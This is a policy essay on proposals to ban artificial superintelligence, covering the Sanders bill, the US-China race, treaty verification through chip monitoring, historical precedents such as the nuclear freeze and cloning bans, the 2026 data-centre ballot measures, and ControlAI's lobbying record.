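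Some AI company employees have taken a harder line than their employers. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes two who support the Act. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. He called a ban "for the foreseeable future" a positive change, though the Act's ban would be permanent.

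People who agree on the danger also argue about what else belongs in a bill. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data-centre bill, for example, would restrict exports of AI technology to countries without suitable laws on AI safety and workers' protection. In an exchange on Asterisk magazine's Substack, one participant objected that this would use up America's lead in AI on pushing other countries to adopt "American labor and environmental priorities", and wanted export controls used on their own, as a safety tool. The other replied that the bill's latest press release opened with the safety of humanity and that the bill's conditions included existential risk. Labour and environmental clauses may attract allies who don't fear extinction, but they also give some people who do fear it a reason to vote against the bill.

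The Trump administration rejects the aim all these people share. At the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Forkast reports that the G20 countries had endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise governments against creating new regulators specifically for AI, earlier that month at a meeting co-hosted by two of Trump's officials. In June Trump signed an order inviting companies to share new models with the government before release, but it was voluntary, like the accord that followed.

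This limits what a radical flank can achieve in Washington for now. Looking moderate next to Sanders helps advocates only if officials might accept a moderate proposal, and the administration objects to any new AI regulator, which rules out many proposals milder than a ban. The effect could be greater in the states, where governors and legislators are already writing rules.

### What about China?

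The most common practical objection to a ban or pause is that China wouldn't join it. If the United States stopped and China didn't, the world would face the same danger and China would have the most powerful AI.

The strength of this objection depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Suppose the United States gains 10 points if it builds a safe superintelligence first, loses 10 if China does, and loses 100 if superintelligence kills everyone. If both countries build, each has an even chance of being first. If neither builds, the score is zero. The numbers are invented, but they show when it makes sense to stop. The last two columns give the average result for the United States.

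| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone | What China does | The United States builds | The United States stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Stops | +8.9 | 0 |
| 1% | Builds | −1 | −10.9 |
| 10% | Stops | −1 | 0 |
| 10% | Builds | −10 | −19 |
| 10% with one builder, 30% in a race | Builds | −30 | −19 |

At 1%, the United States does better by building, whether or not China builds. Trump talks about the subject in roughly this way. At 10%, the United States should stop if China stops and build if China builds, so it badly needs to know which China is doing. Chinese leaders who accepted similar numbers would be in the same position. The last row assumes that two countries racing each other would cut corners and triple the danger. In that case the United States would do better to stop even if China kept building, although the result would still be grim.

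So the China objection is a good argument against stopping alone in the middle case, but a poor one against stopping together. Several AI company leaders seem to agree. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

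Sanders replies that a ban would have to be international. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that "we can do that again now". His Act would make it American policy to seek agreements banning superintelligence everywhere, and would use export controls to keep other countries from building it.

The treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 fits his comparison best. It eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases. This precedent is encouraging because the two governments deeply distrusted each other. But inspectors could count missiles, which have only one use, while the same chips can run a hospital's software one day and train a forbidden model the next.

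Supporters of a treaty would start by monitoring AI chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, only a few factories can make the best ones, and the data centres that house them use too much electricity to hide easily. Inspectors could register large stocks of chips, visit the data centres and check what the machines were computing. This would work best against huge training runs, but less well as researchers learned to do more with fewer chips, as DeepSeek did. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares drafted would therefore also restrict some research, which would be much harder to verify because scientists can develop ideas without using chips that inspectors could track.

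Some of this has support beyond the Act's sponsors. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Steinhauser has also asked for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. After Trump met Xi Jinping in late September, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. These talks are a long way from inspections, but they make it harder to dismiss an agreement with China as impossible.

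There is a gap between Sanders's reply and his Act, however, because the American pause would start at once and the international agreement would come later. Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, had objected to this. He responded that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for compulsory rules, but it leaves open what would happen if Chinese laboratories kept working during the pause.

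Congress could close the gap by delaying the pause until China accepted a matching one with inspections. Hassabis and Amodei would then have little excuse for opposing it, given what they have said. But the Chinese government could keep an American safety law from taking effect by refusing to sign.

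## Does public alarm stop a technology?

Public alarm has helped to stop technologies, mostly when companies had little to lose and people had an alternative. AI fits neither condition well. In November 2026 American voters backed limits on data centres almost everywhere the question was on the ballot. But those measures didn't concern superintelligence, and the bill to ban it has little chance of becoming law soon.

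### Nine states out of ten

Americans have tried before to stop a dangerous technology by voting. In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In polls, about seven in ten Americans supported a freeze, and in 1982 nine of the ten states that held referendums on it voted yes. The votes were only advisory, and Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding version in 1983, but the Senate rejected it. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

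Reagan won 59% of the vote in 1984. If around 70% of voters still supported a nuclear freeze, at least about 29% wanted one and voted for him. He had offered them other hopes, including talks on cutting the American and Soviet arsenals and a planned missile shield. People who feared nuclear war could settle for those, much as most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory standards to a ban.

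On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Researchers measured public opinion before and after the broadcast. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled national samples and found almost no change in views on nuclear policy. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also found only modest effects on policy opinions. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that viewers became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war and said they were more willing to act against nuclear weapons.

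Most viewers already feared nuclear war and supported a freeze, so the film could not change their opinions much. ABC also followed it with an interview with Reagan's secretary of state, so viewers immediately heard the other side.

The film's most important viewer may have been Reagan, who saw it at Camp David six weeks before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He refused the freeze that the campaign wanted, and it never happened, but four years later he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the film or the freeze movement deserves, and Gorbachev's rise to power probably mattered more than either.

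### Cloning and crops

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks, Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature the following January, and dozens of countries have since banned it. In 2001, 88% of Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong.

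No movement had to persuade these people, and hardly anyone was making money from human cloning. Infertile couples already had IVF and donated eggs. Dolly was also the only lamb born from 277 attempts, which gave doctors a good reason not to try cloning humans.

Even so, Congress never passed a ban. The House voted in 2001 and 2003 to outlaw all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for medical research. Nearly everyone opposed cloning babies, but patients' groups and the biotechnology industry wanted the embryo research, and the Senate let both bills die. A ban on superintelligence could fail in the same way if its definition includes systems that hospitals and programmers already use.

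Genetically modified crops became standard in the United States but not in Europe. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and modified varieties now make up more than 90% of the country's maize, soya and cotton. The crops reached Europe just as the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, so shoppers had little faith in official assurances about food. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015, more than half of its members have opted out of growing them.

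Nobody has confirmed any harm to people who eat genetically modified crops. European restrictions lasted partly because they cost Europeans little, since farmers could keep buying ordinary seed and the biggest seller of modified seed, Monsanto, was American. Europe still imports millions of tonnes of modified soya for animal feed, so the restrictions mostly moved the growing elsewhere.

| Technology | Visible harm | Commercial stakes | Detecting a breach | Substitutes | Result |
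|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Two destroyed cities | Large, plus military rivalry | Fairly easy for tests and missiles, harder for warheads | None that either government trusted | No freeze |
| Human reproductive cloning | Dead and deformed animals | Small | Hard in a private clinic | IVF, donated eggs, adoption | Widely prohibited |
| Modified crops | None confirmed in people who eat them | Large in America, small in Europe | Easy, with a laboratory test | Ordinary seed | Grown in America, restricted in Europe |
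| Superintelligence | None yet from superintelligence; break-ins by today's agents | Very large | Easy for huge data centres, harder as training gets cheaper | Today's AI, for most users | No ban |

Money and the availability of substitutes fit these results better than visible harm or ease of detection, though three cases are too few to show which of the two matters more. Nuclear weapons had killed the most people and escaped a freeze, while Europe restricted crops that hadn't hurt anyone. A secret cloning clinic would also be harder to find than a field of maize. Substitutes may matter more than money, judging by the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These were a big business, but governments agreed to cut them in 1987, after the largest producer, DuPont, had come to support limits and was working on replacements.

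AI is hard to stop on both counts. A pharmacy manager such as Denise doesn't need superintelligence, because her current software checks prescriptions well enough. But a company whose share price depends on the next breakthrough has no substitute for it.

### Money on both sides

AI has now gone through the same stages as the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s: polls showing public worry, local votes and a bill in Congress. It also became an issue in the elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won the House and the Senate.

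Public First, a network of political funds that wants stricter AI regulation, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, and Leading the Future, a network that wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Public First's main fund had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Leading the Future's donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen.

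Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races still uncalled. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was better at persuading voters. In the best-known contest, a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. But the victory cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected, and the network's only named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again.

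Political spending didn't reliably get politicians to adopt donors' views either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Both networks also mostly stayed out of the general election, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

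Neither network supported a ban, and NDTV Profit describes both as "unabashed promoters of AI". Voters who wanted superintelligence outlawed could choose a candidate who agreed, but most of the big AI money supporting regulation came from a company that builds advanced models.

Campaigns spent about $173 million on advertising about data centres, nearly all of it negative, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact in *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026). This was more than the two networks spent combined.

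Some candidates did mention the larger danger. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that technology bosses were building bunkers while warning that their own AI "risks human extinction". He used the warning to attack the people who give it, and most voters may have heard it in that form.

### How much did AI decide?

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in the NBC exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. According to other reports, the question covered AI and data centres together. A voter could answer "major factor" because her electricity bill has gone up, and so be counted in the 56% without having changed her mind about superintelligence.

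Many voters consider AI a serious issue, but few decide their vote on it. In an Associated Press survey of roughly 100,000 voters, about six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it, and about a quarter called it crucial to their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). About nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor. A month earlier, AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), with 44% of registered voters calling it very important.

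The evidence that anger about data centres helped the Democrats in the midterms is less clear than the headlines suggested. An August survey of 1,000 adults found that 48% of those who opposed local data centres planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The researchers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that the link remained after they allowed for party and ideology. But the link may exist because people who already leaned Democratic adopted the party's line on data centres.

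Election results suggest a smaller effect. Heath's *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* reports that the climate news site Heatmap found that places fighting data centres largely voted for the same parties as before. In Boulder City, Nevada, 71% of voters voted against allowing data centres on city land. The same voters comfortably re-elected a mayor who was open to having one, and gave the Republican governor a slightly larger share of the vote than in 2022. Like the people who backed both Reagan and the freeze, they treated the technology and the politician as separate choices.

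### The data-centre votes

By early the morning after the midterms, voters had passed 33 restrictions on data centres, out of 45 local measures on data centres. Six more restrictions were heading for victory, one had lost and five places hadn't reported. These early figures come from a tracking website, Data Centers on the Ballot, cited in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

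National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives a fuller count of 41 measures in ten states, with voters favouring limits in 40. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports a total for the whole year from the reference site Ballotpedia: voters chose limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided. The two counts agree because the yearly total includes six local votes held earlier in the year, and voters chose limits in all six, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). In early April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* had listed only five measures.

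*Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) puts the average margin against data centers at 49 percentage points and notes that strongly Republican Edgewater, Florida, and strongly Democratic Alhambra, California, both voted for prohibitions. *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports an estimate by Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. That estimate comes from one side of the fight, but the industry's spending clearly did not prevent these defeats.

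The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a data centre was already going ahead. Local leaders persuaded voters that restrictions would cost the town revenue. Harwood is only one case, but it fits the precedents because its voters believed they had revenue to lose.

Most voters elsewhere seem to have been thinking about local effects. Isabel Nissley, who covered the Ohio votes, heard mainly about electricity bills, though residents also complained to her about noise, pollution, water and secretive officials, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, said that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door, in an article that Mother Jones republished from the news site Capital B.

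The August survey best measures how much fear of AI contributed to people's opposition because, unlike Quinnipiac's March poll, it let them give their reasons in their own words.

| Reason given, August 2026 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Utility costs | 10% |

The 13% includes people who dislike the companies or want better rules, so the share who feared extinction must be smaller. But people tend to give the first reason that comes to mind, and they may have others. Someone who distrusts AI may find it easier to complain about a data centre's noise. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them.

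### What a 25-megawatt limit would stop

Many of the measures apply only to large sites, typically those that would draw more than 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval.

These limits would not prevent anyone from training a powerful model. An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so a data centre just under the limit could run roughly 17,500 of them. At a realistic 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each, these chips could do the roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations needed to train GPT-4 in about 33 days. The treaty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares drafted would require monitoring of anyone with more than 16 such chips.

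The newest models need far more computing than GPT-4 did, so a national 25-megawatt limit would slow their makers, but a limit in one town mostly sends them to another. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expect tighter rules and some movement between states, much as European restrictions moved the growing of genetically modified soya to other continents. National Law Review adds that existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents, so the votes could enrich the companies that have already built them.

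Enough local votes could still deter companies from building in a state. WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* quotes an industry lobbyist admitting that there are "a lot of questions about Ohio's attractiveness". Campaigners in Ohio are collecting signatures for a statewide ban on large data centres, which would be much harder for companies to avoid than a ban in Trenton.

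Opposition to data centres is the most successful popular revolt against the AI industry. ControlAI, a leading campaign for a ban, doesn't support moratoriums on data centres, because they don't address the extinction risk. That position is consistent, but it means ControlAI gives up the chance to recruit people who have just won a vote.

### The bill in the new Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is still in committee. The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee and the House version to the Oversight Committee, according to The Standard (2026). Both will die if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January. Bernie Sanders plans to revive the Senate version when the new Congress meets that month, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Yassamin Ansari, one of the House sponsors, wants the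 bill's measures at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

Democratic control should make a hearing easier to get, since the majority party chairs the committees. Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, wants the new majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. That could mean the ban, but it could also mean a law on jobs or electricity prices.

Passing the bill is much harder. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and Donald Trump could veto any bill that passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has already ruled out compulsory licensing of new models, which is milder than a ban. Many Democrats may also prefer to work on other issues. About four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, compared with eight in ten for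 the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.

The 1983 freeze resolution suggests that supporters might realistically get a vote in one chamber, but no law, before Trump leaves office in January 2029. But the election frightened some politicians. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than they fear pro-AI spending, according to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit. If he is right, that will most likely help milder bills on audits or electricity costs, which more Republicans could support.

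### Going straight to the legislators

Besides sponsoring videos aimed at the public, ControlAI has tried to persuade politicians one at a time. Its British effort began in December 2024 with about three staff on the task and no parliamentary contacts. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office, and 125 legislators had signed its statement. These figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum.

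The 125 who signed the statement recognise the extinction risk and describe superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. But they ask for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which a government could introduce without banning anything. Some of them may support a prohibition, but signing the statement isn't evidence that they do.

ControlAI says that about 48.5% of politicians who didn't already support it signed after a meeting. If each of 160 meetings was with a different unconvinced politician, about 78 signed that way. That leaves about 47 who signed by email or before the meeting had properly begun, which suggests they needed little persuading. We don't know whether the news, their constituents or a colleague had already persuaded them.

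The campaign has also produced an amendment to a government cyber security bill and two debates in the House of Lords. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled the amendment, NC12, on 18 March 2026. ControlAI helped to draft it, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency and require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. The assessment presents this as the first time Parliament has considered such powers, but also reports that the Commons had not yet considered the amendment. A few MPs can table an amendment without the majority support it needs to pass.

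In the United States, ControlAI has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. It claims to have given more than 100 briefings to "members of Congress and staff", but most were with staff. The assessment counts 18 members, along with staff at more than 90 offices, over about nine months. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about the same time.

### Is it faster than other campaigns?

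lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI's British work with eight other campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient they found. They disclose an obvious conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI could comment on their draft. They also recommend that donors give it more money.

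Their headline comparison counts everyone who signed. ControlAI's 125 signatories include 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and roughly 46 members of the House of Lords, none of whom can vote in the Commons. The comparison is less favourable when only MPs are counted.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs a year | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs |
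| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 1 year | 87 | 61% already wanted a referendum |
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 | About 10,000 emails |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 75,523 registered supporters |

ControlAI had the hardest start because few MPs had heard of superintelligence in 2024, while the other three campaigned on subjects Parliament had debated for years. The Big Ask also required less of MPs, who only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion. But on this measure ControlAI is no faster than Zero Hour, which is its closest match according to the assessment and has fewer people working on Parliament.

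All the comparisons depend on judgment calls by lgonza and the co-author, who picked the eight campaigns and decided how demanding each request was. They took the data on ControlAI from its own reports and staff.

### Legislators without voters

Meetings are a good way to collect signatures. Roughly half of the meetings with unconvinced politicians produced one, while the 10,000 or so emails from ControlAI's British subscribers produced an estimated five to ten in total, or at most one per 1,000 emails.

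Signatures haven't yet produced a law. British governments control most of Parliament's time, and AI companies have concentrated on lobbying ministers. The assessment found 530 ministerial meetings with the industry and its allies over about the same period, and roughly one with ControlAI. An MP who has signed a statement can't easily overcome these obstacles, especially if none of her constituents will notice whether she tries.

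Politicians can act without a mass movement, as they did on cloning, when the public already agrees and few people would lose money. When the stakes are higher, they usually need voters' support. The Big Ask campaign combined lobbying with letters from 200,000 people. The British government promised a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008.

Support confined to legislators can also disappear when they lose their seats. The Conservative Environment Network spent 15 years building a group of more than 130 MPs who backed broad environmental principles, but the group had 49 after the 2024 election.
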